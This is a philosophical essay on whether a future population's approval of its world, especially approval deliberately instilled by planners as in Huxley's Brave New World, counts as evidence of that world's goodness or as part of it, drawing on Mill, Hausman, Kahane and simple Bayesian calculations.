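# Future people's endorsement of their world: evidence that it is good, or part of what makes it good

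## What it means for a future population to endorse its world

A population endorses its world when its members judge their lives and their society favourably on the whole. This endorsement seems to count in the society's favour. It is less clear how it counts, and how much, if earlier people arranged for them to approve.

Suppose a group of planners founds a society with rigid hereditary ranks. They write the school curriculum, control the newspapers and broadcasts, and perhaps select the temperaments that parents pass on, so that later generations will find the ranks right and natural. Several centuries later, nearly everyone approves of the hierarchy, including nearly everyone at the bottom. Their approval is sincere, and nobody forces them to express it.

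The familiar version of this story is Huxley's (1932) novel *Brave New World*, in which the World State's technicians grow embryos in bottles and sort them into castes, from Alphas at the top to Epsilons at the bottom. The director of a hatchery tells visiting students that all conditioning aims at "making people like their unescapable social destiny." Embryos due to work in the tropics pass through hot and cool tunnels, and technicians give them painful X-rays in the cool ones, so that they dread cold by the time they leave their bottles. Other staff later teach them to love heat. Children hear moral lessons whispered in their sleep. When Lenina says she is glad not to be an Epsilon, her companion Henry answers that if she were one, her conditioning would have made her "no less thankful" that she was not a Beta or an Alpha. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley described the political ideal behind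 this conditioning as a state whose subjects need no coercion "because they love their servitude."

The planners' society is a harder case than Huxley's because it is milder. Huxley's technicians starve Epsilon embryos of oxygen to keep them dull, and a reader can dismiss an Epsilon's contentment on that ground alone. The people in the planners' society have ordinary intelligence, take no drugs, and can read, argue and compare. They differ from people elsewhere in that someone intended them to judge their world as they do.

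Shapers, the people or institutions that deliberately form the values of later inhabitants, may sincerely believe in what they teach. In Plato's *Republic 3*, Socrates proposes a "royal lie" for the ideal city, which he hopes may deceive even the rulers. *Why the Philosopher Kings will believe the Noble Lie* (Rowett 2015) recounts that citizens are told that metals formed in their souls while they lay in the earth, and that these metals determine their careers and their place in society. Similarly, Huxley's Henry conditions embryos for a living and repeats that everybody is happy now, a sentence he heard a hundred and fifty times a night for twelve years. The planners in the running example may also believe sincerely in the hierarchy. Their sincerity affects how harshly to judge them, but it does not show that they were right.

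### Whose attitude, and to what

Endorsement is a person's favourable overall judgement of, or attitude to, their life or society. This definition is deliberately broad, and it covers kinds of endorsement that differ in several important ways.

People can endorse different things about their world. A labourer in the lowest rank of a society may be content with life but think the ranks unjust, or be miserable but think them just. People can also endorse the values by which they judge. Those who shape a population's values can easily secure this kind of endorsement, since people who assess their values by those same values will tend to find them sound. This is also true when the shaping isn't sinister. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies the point to modern Western values, arguing that people formed by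 a process will naturally prefer its results to what came before.

Endorsing a world can mean judging it to be good or liking it. Life satisfaction theories, as *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) describes them, hold that well-being consists in a person's judgement of how their life is going overall. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, examines Dale Dorsey's related view that something is good for a person if, under the proper conditions, they would believe it to be good for them. Liking differs from judgement because it cannot be true or false, as with liking the taste of chocolate. People in the planners' society both believe the hierarchy is good and feel at home in it, but shapers could in principle produce either attitude without the other.

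Endorsement can also be more or less reflective. Lenina's opinion that everybody is happy is close to a recitation. Henry explains that Epsilons do not mind their lot because they have no idea what it is like to be anything else, so their contentment is uninformed as well. An inhabitant of the planners' society who has studied societies without ranks, and still prefers this one, endorses it in a more demanding sense. Philosophers who want only some endorsement to count impose genuineness conditions, which are requirements on how a person came to hold the attitude or what sustains it. The bare definition includes no such conditions, but it does require that the person actually have the attitude. Bernard Marx only professes endorsement when he shouts with the others at a communal rite in Huxley's novel and afterwards agrees that it was wonderful, although he felt nothing.

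Manufactured endorsement, or manufactured consent, is endorsement that shapers produce by changing people's attitudes rather than the things those attitudes are about. A government that wins approval by curing a disease has not manufactured that approval. Huxley's tropical workers are a less clear case. Henry Foster says that the hatchery conditions them "to thrive on heat" and that colleagues upstairs will teach them to love it. If they really do thrive on heat, their love of it fits the people they have become, even though the technicians produced both the fit and the love. Selecting inherited temperaments raises a similar difficulty, because planners ensure that people who would have objected are never born, rather than changing any particular person's mind.

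### From individual attitudes to a population's

A population has no attitudes beyond those of its members, so "the inhabitants endorse their world" must be shorthand for some pattern among their attitudes. The simplest reading is about how many of them endorse it. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) classes an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but locks itself into a form with little or no value, as an existential catastrophe. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopia, Ord sorts such worlds by how many inhabitants want them: nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one.

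Behaviour is a poor guide to endorsement, because a dystopia that nobody wants could still last. The entry borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks and must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the arrangement but upholds it, so an observer who mistook compliance for consent would conclude that everyone supports it.

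Ninety-five per cent approval means something different if the dissenters make up the whole of the lowest rank than if they are spread evenly across the ranks. Headcounts are also limited because they cannot include animals or the people who would have existed if history had gone differently. In the running example, nearly everyone in every rank approves of both their own life and their society. These stipulations remove the easy objections that a contented majority is outvoting a wretched minority or that people have merely made the best of a bad system.

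### Evidence, ingredient and deference

The philosopher David Velleman distinguishes three ways in which someone's approval might matter. In *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), which is about assisted suicide, he explains why others should generally defer to a person on whether that person's life is worth living. First, the person is "not an infallible judge, of course, but usually more reliable than anyone else." Second, the judgement is "to some extent self-fulfilling", because merely liking or disliking aspects of a life can make them, to some extent, good or bad for the person who lives it. Third, respect for autonomy may require deference to a person's considered judgement even where there is reason to think it mistaken.

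Approval can be related to value in three ways. It has an evidential role when it gives reason to believe that a future is good without making it good. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the approval if the future is good divided by its probability if the future is not good. Approval has a constitutive role when it is part of what makes the future good. The third relation, deference, concerns what others may do to people, and on Velleman's account it can hold even when those people's judgement is false. Deference is therefore relevant only where consent is at issue, for instance when someone proposes to dismantle a hierarchy against the wishes of those who live in it.

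Suppose a labourer in the lowest rank says that life there is good. On the evidential reading, this is testimony from someone well placed to judge, and the planners' influence on the labourer is a reason to question it. An argument that an attitude is less justified, or not justified at all, because of what caused it is called a debunking argument. On the constitutive reading, the labourer's liking for the work is part of what makes that life good, and it is not obvious that it counts for less because someone brought it about.

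Velleman's passage covers less than the running example needs. It gives people special standing to judge their own good but not their neighbours', so when a thousand people endorse their society, each is at best an expert on one life in it. Velleman also denies that this standing extends to dignity, the worth each person has simply as a person, which is not a benefit to anyone. On that question a person's opinion carries "no more weight than anyone else's". If this is right, the labourer can speak with authority about whether low rank makes for a pleasant life, but has no particular authority on whether a system of ranks insults the people at the bottom.

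### The direction of explanation

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether a thing is holy because the gods love it, or whether they love it because it is holy. According to the University of Notre Dame's *What Does God Want, and Why?*, philosophers now use the dialogue's name for any forced choice about which of two things explains the other. For the planners' society, the choice is whether people approve of it because it is good, or whether it is good because they approve.

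For approval to be evidence of goodness, something like this must be true: people approve because their society is good, or because of something that goes along with its being good. For approval to be part of what makes the society good, the society must be good because people approve. The running example complicates this by supplying another explanation, that people approve because the planners arranged for them to. That explanation competes directly with the claim that they approve because the society is good. It doesn't compete in the same way with the claim that the society is good because they approve, since that claim is about what approval does once it exists, not where it came from.

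Whether attitudes explain value or value explains attitudes may vary with the subject. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, accepts that the attitude-first answer looks misguided for morality, for the reasons Socrates gave, but finds it much more tempting for well-being. Chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla for someone who likes it better, and there seems to be no prior fact about the ice cream that the liking has to get right. Sobel also thinks that liking, wanting and loving are better candidates than believing for what makes something good for a person, since believing that chocolate is better for you does not plausibly make it so. This suggests that, within endorsement, the judgement that one's life is good serves mainly as evidence, while the liking is more likely to be part of what makes the life good. The distinction is rough, because life-satisfaction theorists hold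 that the judgement itself is part of what makes a life good, and a liking can also be evidence that something in the person's circumstances is going well.

Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, use a revised form of the Euthyphro test to classify whole theories of well-being as subjective or objective. They propose that a theory is subjective because of the role it gives to "warrantless" attitudes in grounding well-being. These are, roughly, attitudes that no merit in their object calls for. Value that comes from such attitudes is the opposite of independent value, which a thing has regardless of anyone's attitude to it.

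### Good for them, good overall, legitimate

"Good" has been ambiguous so far, and the ambiguity can make the planners' society look better or worse than it is.

A society may be good for its inhabitants, which is a matter of their well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is non-instrumentally good for a person, meaning good for them in itself and not only as a means. Velleman adopts Stephen Darwall's analysis, on which a person's good is what it would be rational to want for that person's sake. Endorsement has a stronger claim to be part of this kind of goodness than of any other.

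A society may also be good overall. Welfarists hold that well-being is the only value, but even on their view, what is good overall can differ from what is good for the inhabitants, because a society affects outsiders and animals and its founding may have prevented a better one. Those who reject welfarism have further reasons to distinguish the two. Velleman holds that a value needs someone who could appreciate it but need not benefit anybody. If the planners' schools let an old literature die out, and no one alive misses it, the world may have lost something even though no inhabitant is worse off.

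Legitimacy is a separate question. It concerns whether those who hold power have a right to it, and whether they were entitled to shape other people's values as they did. Rulers may lack that right even if the population is contented, or have it and still govern badly. People most naturally appeal to consent when judging legitimacy, and manufactured consent looks most suspect there, because the planners' power would be justified by the agreement of people they had made inclined to agree. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-run future, explicitly leaves aside whether a great future requires a just or legitimate process as well as a good outcome. A concern with institutions is not necessarily a concern with legitimacy either. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, separate the question of which institutions are best from that of which outcomes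 are best, but they judge institutions largely by how well they steer towards good outcomes.

### Why the long-term future raises the question

Parents, churches and governments have always shaped people's values, and much of what follows applies to them. Writers on the long-term future have two further reasons to care about how values are shaped.

Most of what is at stake in the future may depend on how good it is, not just on whether there is one. MacAskill puts the chance that humanity avoids near-term catastrophe this century above 80 per cent, and the expected value of the future in that case below 10 per cent of the best that is feasible. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. These calculations presuppose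 a standard for how good a future is, and much depends on whether that standard includes the inhabitants' approval. If approval were the only standard, the easiest way to achieve an excellent future might be to change people's attitudes rather than their world.

MacAskill's argument does not depend on there being objective moral facts. A skeptic about such facts can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences he or she would have after some ideal process of reflection. The planners' society remains a problem, because the skeptic can still fear a future whose contented inhabitants live by values the skeptic would reject on reflection.

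The other reason is permanence. Past attempts to fix a people's values in place have had to contend with wavering supporters, rival states and children who disagreed with their parents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, lists ways in which these obstacles might weaken: AI supporters whose loyalty does not lapse, a single government with no outside competitor, and technology for choosing one's own preferences, other people's, and those of future generations. None of this is certain, and people who could alter their own values might diverge. Forethought expects that in some cases people who began much alike will modify themselves into very different beings. But a regime that wanted lasting agreement would have better tools for it than the sleep-teaching in Huxley's *Brave New World*.

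Those tools would also silence complaint, which moral progress has often relied on. Forethought observes that societies moved away from cruelty and subjugation partly because the victims protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens cannot do this, and people who never exist cannot object to their non-existence. Designers of digital minds could create beings that never complain and genuinely enjoy their servitude, even though it might still be bad. The EA Forum entry gives a more extreme case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a technologically advanced civilization no longer contains any conscious beings. Its inhabitants might insist that their lives were worth living, but on many theories of well-being this would not be true of any of them.

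## Endorsement as evidence that a future is good

The best-known argument from what people want to what is worth wanting comes from John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). People prove that an object is visible by seeing it and that a sound is audible by hearing it. In the same way, Mill says, "the sole evidence it is possible to produce" that something is desirable is that people actually desire it.

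This fails as a proof. "Visible" means able to be seen, whereas "desirable" means worth desiring, and people often desire things that are not worth it. The philosopher G. E. Moore made this objection in 1903. But Mill made a more modest claim, about evidence, and the essay *Mill's Utilitarianism* examines that claim separately from what he thinks the evidence shows. A long queue outside a bakery is a reason to expect good bread, although the queue does not make the bread good. It is a reason only because people who queue for bread can usually tell good from bad. Mill needs a similar assumption, that what people want depends at least loosely on what is worth wanting. He gives it little support, beyond saying that if people did not already treat happiness as an end, nothing could convince them that it was one.

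The word "sole" is also too strong. An observer of the planners' hierarchy could find out how long people in the lowest rank live and how often their superiors beat them, without asking anyone's opinion of the ranks.

Mill also thinks that to find out which of two pleasures is better, we should consult the desires of people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, he says that one is more desirable. A contented fool may disagree with Socrates about which life is better, but the fool has known only one of the two. Mill anticipates the objection that people who have known intellectual pleasures often give them up. He replies that these people have lost the capacity for such pleasures, usually because their work and company gave them no chance to exercise it, so their later preference does not count. This is probably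 true of some people, but the reply is risky because anyone defending a ranking could use it to disqualify every judge who disagreed.

### When preferences indicate welfare

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, developed a more careful account of how wanting something can be evidence that it is good. Welfare economists assess policies by how well off they make people. They commonly measure this by how far people's preferences are satisfied, and infer the preferences from what people would pay. Hausman and McPherson reject the idea that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, because people sometimes prefer things for other people's sake, and false beliefs can lead even a selfish person to prefer what is worse for them. But they think preferences reliably indicate what is good for people who are concerned with their own interests and reasonably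 good at judging them. On this view, economists can use preferences as evidence without settling what welfare is.

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, writes that Hausman's version of the evidential account requires people to have true beliefs about the available alternatives, to be competent at judging what is good for them, and to aim at their own good when they choose. Hersch's example is a drink that contains arsenic. A person who meets all three conditions will not drink it. Someone who does not know what arsenic is may drink it, and so may someone in an emotional crisis who wrongly thinks that dying would be better. A third person might drink it knowingly, because nothing else will convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisoned. That choice may be admirable, but it is not evidence that arsenic is good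 for the drinker. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, concludes that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare.

Hausman and McPherson were writing about preferences, and endorsing a life is not the same as choosing it. Most people never chose the society they live in, but similar conditions seem to apply to their endorsement of it. A labourer's approval of life in the lowest rank is better evidence if they know the relevant facts, can judge such things, and are thinking about how the life goes for the person living it.

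Endorsement of a whole society is harder to fit into this account. A labourer who thinks that the social ranks are just, or that they please the ancestors, is not reporting on anyone's welfare. Like Velleman's, this account therefore gives most weight to what people say about their own lives.

### One witness

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much a report of endorsement should change an observer's mind. In its odds form it reads:

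posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the society is good divided by the probability that it is bad, before the observer hears the report. The posterior odds are the same ratio after the observer hears it.

Suppose nobody set out to form a society's values, and its people picked up their opinions from parents, friends, books and quarrels, as people usually do. A distant observer knows almost nothing about the society and gives it a 0.5 chance of being good, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The observer then learns that one inhabitant, picked at random, endorses life there. Some people approve of bad societies out of loyalty or habit, so suppose the chance of this endorsement is 0.9 if the society is good and 0.3 if it is bad. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 1, or a 0.75 probability that the society is good.

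If the inhabitant had dissented instead, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh, and the probability would have fallen to 0.125. Dissent changes the observer's estimate more than approval does, because dissent is rare in a good society while approval is fairly common in a bad one. The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. An observer who first gave the society only a 0.1 chance of being good would raise that to 0.25 on hearing the endorsement, and would still think the society probably bad.

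None of this makes the society good. The same approval would have been just as sincere in the bad society, and it would have misled the observer.

### Where the likelihoods come from

The figures 0.9 and 0.3 are invented, and much of the criticism of the evidential account is in effect about how anyone could replace them with real ones. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that Hausman and McPherson's defence is incomplete because they still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or in some other sense the best available evidence of well-being.

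Endorsement is evidence that a society is good if its likelihood ratio is above 1, but that evidence may be weak. If 60 per cent of people in bad societies endorsed their lives, one endorsement would raise the observer's probability that the society is good only from 0.5 to 0.6. Someone deciding whether to fix a society's institutions in place for centuries would want stronger evidence.

Hersch's deeper challenge is that to find out how often people endorse bad lives, a researcher must first sort lives into good and bad by some means other than endorsement, much as a hospital checks a quick test for a disease against a slower, better one. Sorting lives this way seems to require a theory of well-being, which Hausman and McPherson had hoped to do without.

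Hausman answers that platitudes are enough for economists to see where people are choosing sensibly. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse, whatever their theory of well-being. Hersch points out that platitudes cover only the cases where nobody needed evidence. He suggests that, on the most charitable reading, researchers check people's choices against platitudes in the easy cases and then trust choices in harder cases that look similar.

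Hersch argues that even if we grant this step, the platitudes support too many measures. They also support treating answers to life-satisfaction surveys as evidence, since people are often competent to say how their lives are going. Several measures may then pass the same check and recommend different things. Hersch uses cases to answer the defence that such conflicts are rare or unimportant. In Redelmeier and Kahneman's study of colonoscopies, patients' preferences had almost no correlation with how long the procedure had lasted (0.03), but a much stronger one with an average of the pain at its worst moment and the pain in the last three minutes (0.67). So a patient may prefer a procedure with more total pain to one with less, if the more painful one ended gently. A researcher who adds up moments of pain and one who asks patients what they prefer will then rank the two procedures differently,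 and the platitudes give no reason to choose one ranking over the other.

People who endorse their whole life are also summarising it afterwards. If they summarise decades of work the way these patients summarised an examination, a labourer's approval may reveal little about how much of that time was miserable.

Platitudes create another difficulty in the planners' society. Hersch takes up Amartya Sen's examples of a contented beggar, landless labourer and subjugated housewife, and says that if such people judge their lives to be going well, platitudes imply that they are not competent judges. If we treat the planners' labourer the same way, as many readers will want to, the platitude decides the case and the labourer's testimony contributes nothing. It is also unclear whose platitudes should count, since Hersch understands them roughly as propositions that people commonly agree on, without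 specifying which people. In the planners' society, everyone may agree that low rank suits those born to it.

Defenders of the evidential account have some replies. In *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, Hausman (2022) accepts that behavioural economics has undermined simple deference to people's preferences. In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck reports Hausman's earlier suggestion that "preference purification", working out what people would prefer if they made no mistakes, could extend the account to more cases. This would help with a labourer who has miscounted the hours or misunderstood the law, but less with one who has the facts right and values obedience above everything else.

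Haybron and Tiberius, whose view Hersch discusses in a second article, offer another reply. They argue that policy should rely on what people value for their own welfare, because nobody has direct access to what is really good for people. They add that, in practice, all the major theories of well-being agree about what matters most for most people. In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, Hersch still doubts that any account can guide policy on well-being as a whole without implicitly relying on a theory of it. Agreement among theories helps with hunger and disease, but much less with a contented hierarchy, where the theories are likely to disagree about whether contentment is enough.

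Hersch's own proposal is a compromise for policymakers, on which well-being consists of experiences that are true to reality and that the person endorses. This gives up some neutrality, but as little as possible, and it makes endorsement part of well-being itself. *Theories of well-being and well-being policy* more simply recommends that policymakers openly state which theory they are relying on.

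Endorsement still seems to be some evidence that a future is good, despite Hersch's challenge. A person doesn't need a theory of well-being to be confident that torture is bad for people and to notice that most victims hate it. But the challenge does show that the evidence is weakest in unfamiliar societies that different theories judge differently, which is where an observer would most like to use it.

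### Preferences as the thing itself

One way to avoid having to check whether endorsement is good evidence is to deny that there is anything further for it to be evidence of. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that welfare consists in the satisfaction of a person's informed preferences, which are those the person can form with accurate information and careful judgement. Fumagalli distinguishes these from the person's actual preferences, which may rest on mistakes, and from the ideal preferences the person would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Informed preferences must also be reasonably consistent, though Fumagalli allows that they may be partly inconsistent and incompletely informed.

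Fumagalli does not object to using the evidential account where its conditions hold, but thinks they hold in only a narrow range of cases. Fumagalli points out that Hausman has acknowledged that people often fail to meet all the conditions at once. When people fail to meet them, or when nobody can tell whether they do, Fumagalli sees no way to decide whether preferences are evidence of welfare without relying on a particular theory of welfare. So the account's neutrality about welfare, which Hausman and McPherson regard as a strength, limits the cases in which it can be used.

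Suppose a well-informed and consistent person prefers one life to another. Hausman and McPherson say the other life might still be better for that person, while Fumagalli says that, at least normally, it could not be. Critics of Fumagalli's kind of theory, such as Richard Kraut, find it hard to believe that something is good for people simply because they prefer it after proper reflection. This dispute is part of the wider debate about desire theories of well-being.

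Fumagalli's conditions concern how well informed and consistent a preference is, and Fumagalli says that they do not require any particular psychological process to have formed it. The labourers in the planners' society could know every relevant fact about the ranks, order their options consistently, and still prefer the life that the planners taught them to want. Under these conditions, their preference could count in full. An evidential theorist would still ask whether people who came to their preferences in that way are good judges of their own interests.

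### Many witnesses

One person's endorsement of their world is weak evidence that it is good. A million endorsements could be very strong evidence, depending on what the people giving them have in common.

Suppose that ten inhabitants of the unshaped society all endorse their lives, and that their opinions are independent, meaning that once we know whether the society is good or bad, learning one person's opinion doesn't help us predict another's. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds that the society is good by 3, so all ten multiply them by 3^10, or 59,049. An observer who began at even odds would be almost certain that the society was good. But if nine of the ten are simply repeating the first, the ten endorsements together multiply the odds by only 3.

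Real populations lie somewhere in between, because people share newspapers, teachers, weather and holidays. Hersch quotes a summary of experiments from the 1980s in which trivial events, such as finding a dime on a photocopier or watching the German football team win a championship game, raised people's reported happiness with their lives as a whole. Researchers dispute how large such effects are, but accidents like finding a coin affect people one at a time and tend to cancel out in a large sample. A larger sample doesn't correct for a football victory, because it changes millions of answers in the same direction on the same day.

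Even an unlikely shared cause of approval can ruin the evidence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance, whether the society is good or bad, that something has led everybody to approve regardless of how their lives are going. Otherwise people judge independently, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, as before. The table shows the factor by which the observer should multiply the odds that the society is good on learning that every witness approves.

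| Witnesses, all approving | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with a 5% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 243 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 7.6 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 3.3 |
| 50 | about 7 × 10²³ | 1.1 |

When the shared cause is included, the ratio rises for the first few witnesses and then falls back towards 1. Even in a good society, one person in ten would dissent, so if people judged independently, all fifty witnesses would approve only about once in two hundred trials. The shared cause has a one in twenty chance, which makes it the more likely explanation of the agreement. Since it is equally likely in good and bad societies, agreement that results from it is not evidence of which kind of society this is.

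In this example, 90 per cent approval would be much stronger evidence of a good society than 100 per cent, since some dissent shows that the shared cause has not been at work. An observer could not rely on this in general, because a subtler influence might win over nine people in ten, and the result would look just like honest approval of a good society. Even a precise count of how many people approve does not show why they approve.

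### What inhabitants know and what they lack

A society's inhabitants know many things about it that outsiders cannot learn from its laws. The law may grant the lowest rank a weekly day of rest, but the people in that rank know whether overseers respect it and how they feel after work on the other six days. If a visitor admires a society and its inhabitants complain about it, the visitor has probably missed something.

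Most inhabitants have no experience of any other way of living. In Huxley's novel, Henry remarks that Epsilons have no idea what it is like to be anything else, and in a milder form this would apply to nearly everyone who has ever lived. Some judgements don't require such experience. A person in constant pain can know that the pain is bad without having lived any other way. But judging whether life under the ranks is better than life without them requires a comparison, and by Mill's test someone who has known only one of the two is not competent to make it.

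The problem is worse for the questions that writers on the long-term future ask. MacAskill measures a future by how much of the best feasible value it achieves. People in a society that achieved a tenth of that value might correctly judge their lives to be very good, with no way of knowing about the other nine tenths. Their endorsement may be decent evidence that their lives are worth living but almost no evidence that their future is close to the best.

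Migrants and people who have lived through a revolution come closer to being Mill's judges. But migrants are not a fair sample, because people who leave a country are more likely to have disliked it. The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a further problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. The change is painless, irreversible and brings new powers. Your friends have already done it. They love their new lives and urge you to join them, but say that you cannot understand what it is like while you are still human.

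Paul uses the case to raise a problem about choice. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about most. Paul argues that nobody can rationally choose such an experience in the usual way, by imagining what it would be like and weighing that against the alternative. Having a first child is one of Paul's real-life examples.

Nearly all the vampires prefer being vampires, and they seem to be ideal witnesses by Mill's standard because they have lived both as humans and as vampires. But the bite that turned them also changed the preferences they use to compare the two lives. If the bite makes everyone love being a vampire, however good or bad that life is, their enthusiasm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a human should ignore it. If vampires can come to regret the change, and some would say so if it had gone badly, their enthusiasm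 is some evidence that being a vampire is good. A human cannot tell which is true by counting enthusiastic vampires. The human's reluctance is no more neutral, because it comes from preferences that suit a human life.

Governments face a milder version of this problem whenever they judge a large reform by asking the people who have lived under it. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) point out that economists usually evaluate policies by how well they satisfy stable preferences, and that a policy that changes preferences also changes the standard used to evaluate it. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026), an article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, raises the same problem for the surveys of happiness and life satisfaction that governments increasingly use. People judge their circumstances by their aspirations, and institutions may change both.

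A simple model shows how reported satisfaction could mislead. Suppose it equals how well people's lives go minus what they aspire to, each scored out of ten. A school reform raises their quality of life from 5 to 7 and their aspirations from 4 to 7. Reported satisfaction falls from 1 to 0, although their lives have improved. A different reform leaves quality of life at 5 and lowers aspirations from 4 to 2, so reported satisfaction rises from 1 to 3. A government that looked only at reported satisfaction would choose the second reform.

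One possible remedy is to consult both sets of preferences. If people favoured a change by their old standards and still favour it by their new ones, the new standards alone cannot explain the approval. This works best when the same people live through the change and can be asked twice. It works badly across several centuries, because nobody has both held the old standards and lived in the new society.

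## How the shaping of values weakens that evidence

In the society that nobody had shaped, one inhabitant's endorsement raised the observer's probability that the society was good from 0.5 to 0.75. Now suppose the observer learns that the planners trained the people in their society to approve of the ranks. The observer can then explain this approval without supposing that life under the ranks is good.

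### The debunking argument

Much of the recent philosophical work on explanations like this is about evolution. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, examines the claim that some moral beliefs are unjustified because natural selection, which favours reproduction and not moral truth, led people to hold them. The argument has a general form that works for other causes too. In the planners' society it would go like this:

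- Causal premise: the labourers believe that the ranks are good because the planners trained them to believe it.
- Epistemic premise: the training is an off-track process, meaning that it forms beliefs without responding to whether they are true.
- Conclusion: the labourers' belief that the ranks are good is unjustified.

The causal premise is not enough by itself, since every belief has causes. Kahane mentions a medical hypothesis that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease. Even if the hypothesis is right, a critic of Marx still has to find fault with the reasons Marx gave. A belief chosen by flipping a coin is different, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the truth was. People in the planners' society are more like a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired him just as much for doing the opposite. With another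 curriculum, the same labourers might have grown up approving of a society without ranks.

Kahane thinks that arguments of this kind assume there is a fact about value that is independent of people's attitudes and that believers can get wrong. On some views of justification, an off-track influence does not undermine a belief while the believer is unaware of it, so a labourer who has never heard of the planners may be reasonable in believing in the ranks. But on any plausible view, the labourer could not reasonably go on believing in them on the same basis after learning what the observer already knows about the planners.

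### What debunking leaves open

The argument's conclusion is that the labourers are not justified in believing that the ranks are good, which doesn't imply that the ranks are bad. Suppose a thermometer reads 20 degrees, and you discover that its needle is stuck. You have lost your reason to think that the room is at 20 degrees, but you haven't gained a reason to think that it is cold. A second, working thermometer that read 5 degrees would give you that reason. Learning about the planners is like learning that the needle is stuck, so an observer who began at even odds on whether the ranks are good should end up close to even odds again.

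People who learn that a government has shaped its subjects' opinions often infer that it had something to hide. They may be right, but this inference is separate from the question of how informative the subjects' approval is, and it depends on how often good and bad governments shape opinions. Suppose the founders of bad societies shape values 80 per cent of the time and the founders of good ones 20 per cent. Learning that a society's values were shaped would then lower the probability that it is good from 0.5 to 0.2, before the observer had spoken to any inhabitants. If both kinds of founders shape values equally often, the probability stays at 0.5 and the news only makes approval less informative.

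Derek Parfit made a similar point about evolved attitudes, in a passage that Kahane quotes. Parfit was discussing attitudes to time, such as preferring a worse pain in the past to a milder one in the future. He thought that an evolutionary explanation of such an attitude neither supports nor undermines the claim that it is justified, with one exception. The explanation defeats the argument that the attitude must be justified because everybody has it, since "we would all have this attitude even if it was not justified". Similarly, nearly everyone in the planners' society would approve of the ranks even if the ranks were not justified, so the fact that they do approve is hardly a reason to think them right.

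Kahane finds Parfit's remark too weak because it affects only the appeal to general agreement. Some beliefs about value rest only on intuition. If a debunking argument discredits the intuition, the believer has no justification left. Looking for a new one would be strange, since people normally look for further support because they already have some reason to think a belief true.

This disagreement matters more for the labourers than for the observer. The observer used the inhabitants' agreement as evidence, which Parfit's remark rules out. The labourers found the ranks right without appealing to agreement, and if they have no other reason for thinking so, Kahane's stronger conclusion applies to them.

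The shaping of values may also weaken the observer's judgment as evidence. Kahane points out that the beliefs on both sides of a dispute can have debunking explanations. An observer whose schoolteachers taught that hereditary ranks are an outrage can't simply assume that their own outrage is the reliable reaction.

### The numbers with shapers

Suppose the planners' training is so effective that an inhabitant of a shaped society endorses life there with probability 0.99 if the society is good and 0.97 if it is bad. The likelihood ratio of an endorsement is then 0.99 / 0.97, or about 1.02, so an endorsement raises the observer's probability that the society is good from 0.5 to only 0.505. If the inhabitant dissents, the ratio is 0.01 / 0.03, or one third, and the probability falls to 0.25.

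An observer will often suspect shaping without being sure of it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that shapers have influenced a society's values, whether the society is good or bad. The probability of an endorsement in a good society is then the average of 0.9 and 0.99, which is 0.945. In a bad society it is the average of 0.3 and 0.97, which is 0.635. An endorsement now raises the probability that the society is good to 0.60.

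| What the observer believes about shaping | Chance of endorsement if good | Chance of endorsement if bad | Probability of good after one endorsement | Probability of good after one dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shaped the society | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 50 per cent chance of shaping | 0.945 | 0.635 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Certain that there was shaping | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.505 | 0.25 |

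Merely suspecting that values were shaped removes more than half of the evidential weight of an endorsement but hardly affects that of a dissent, because a dissent is strong evidence that no one shaped people's values. The observer began by giving shaping a probability of 0.5. One endorsement raises that to 0.62, whereas one dissent lowers it to about 0.05, so the observer can treat the dissent almost as if it came from an unshaped society.

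Even when an observer is certain that planners shaped people's values, dissent is still some evidence about whether the society is good, though assent is almost none. The planners worked to produce approval, so the observer should expect it whatever the society is like. They also worked to prevent complaints, so a complaint probably has some other cause, and a bad life is one of the likelier ones.

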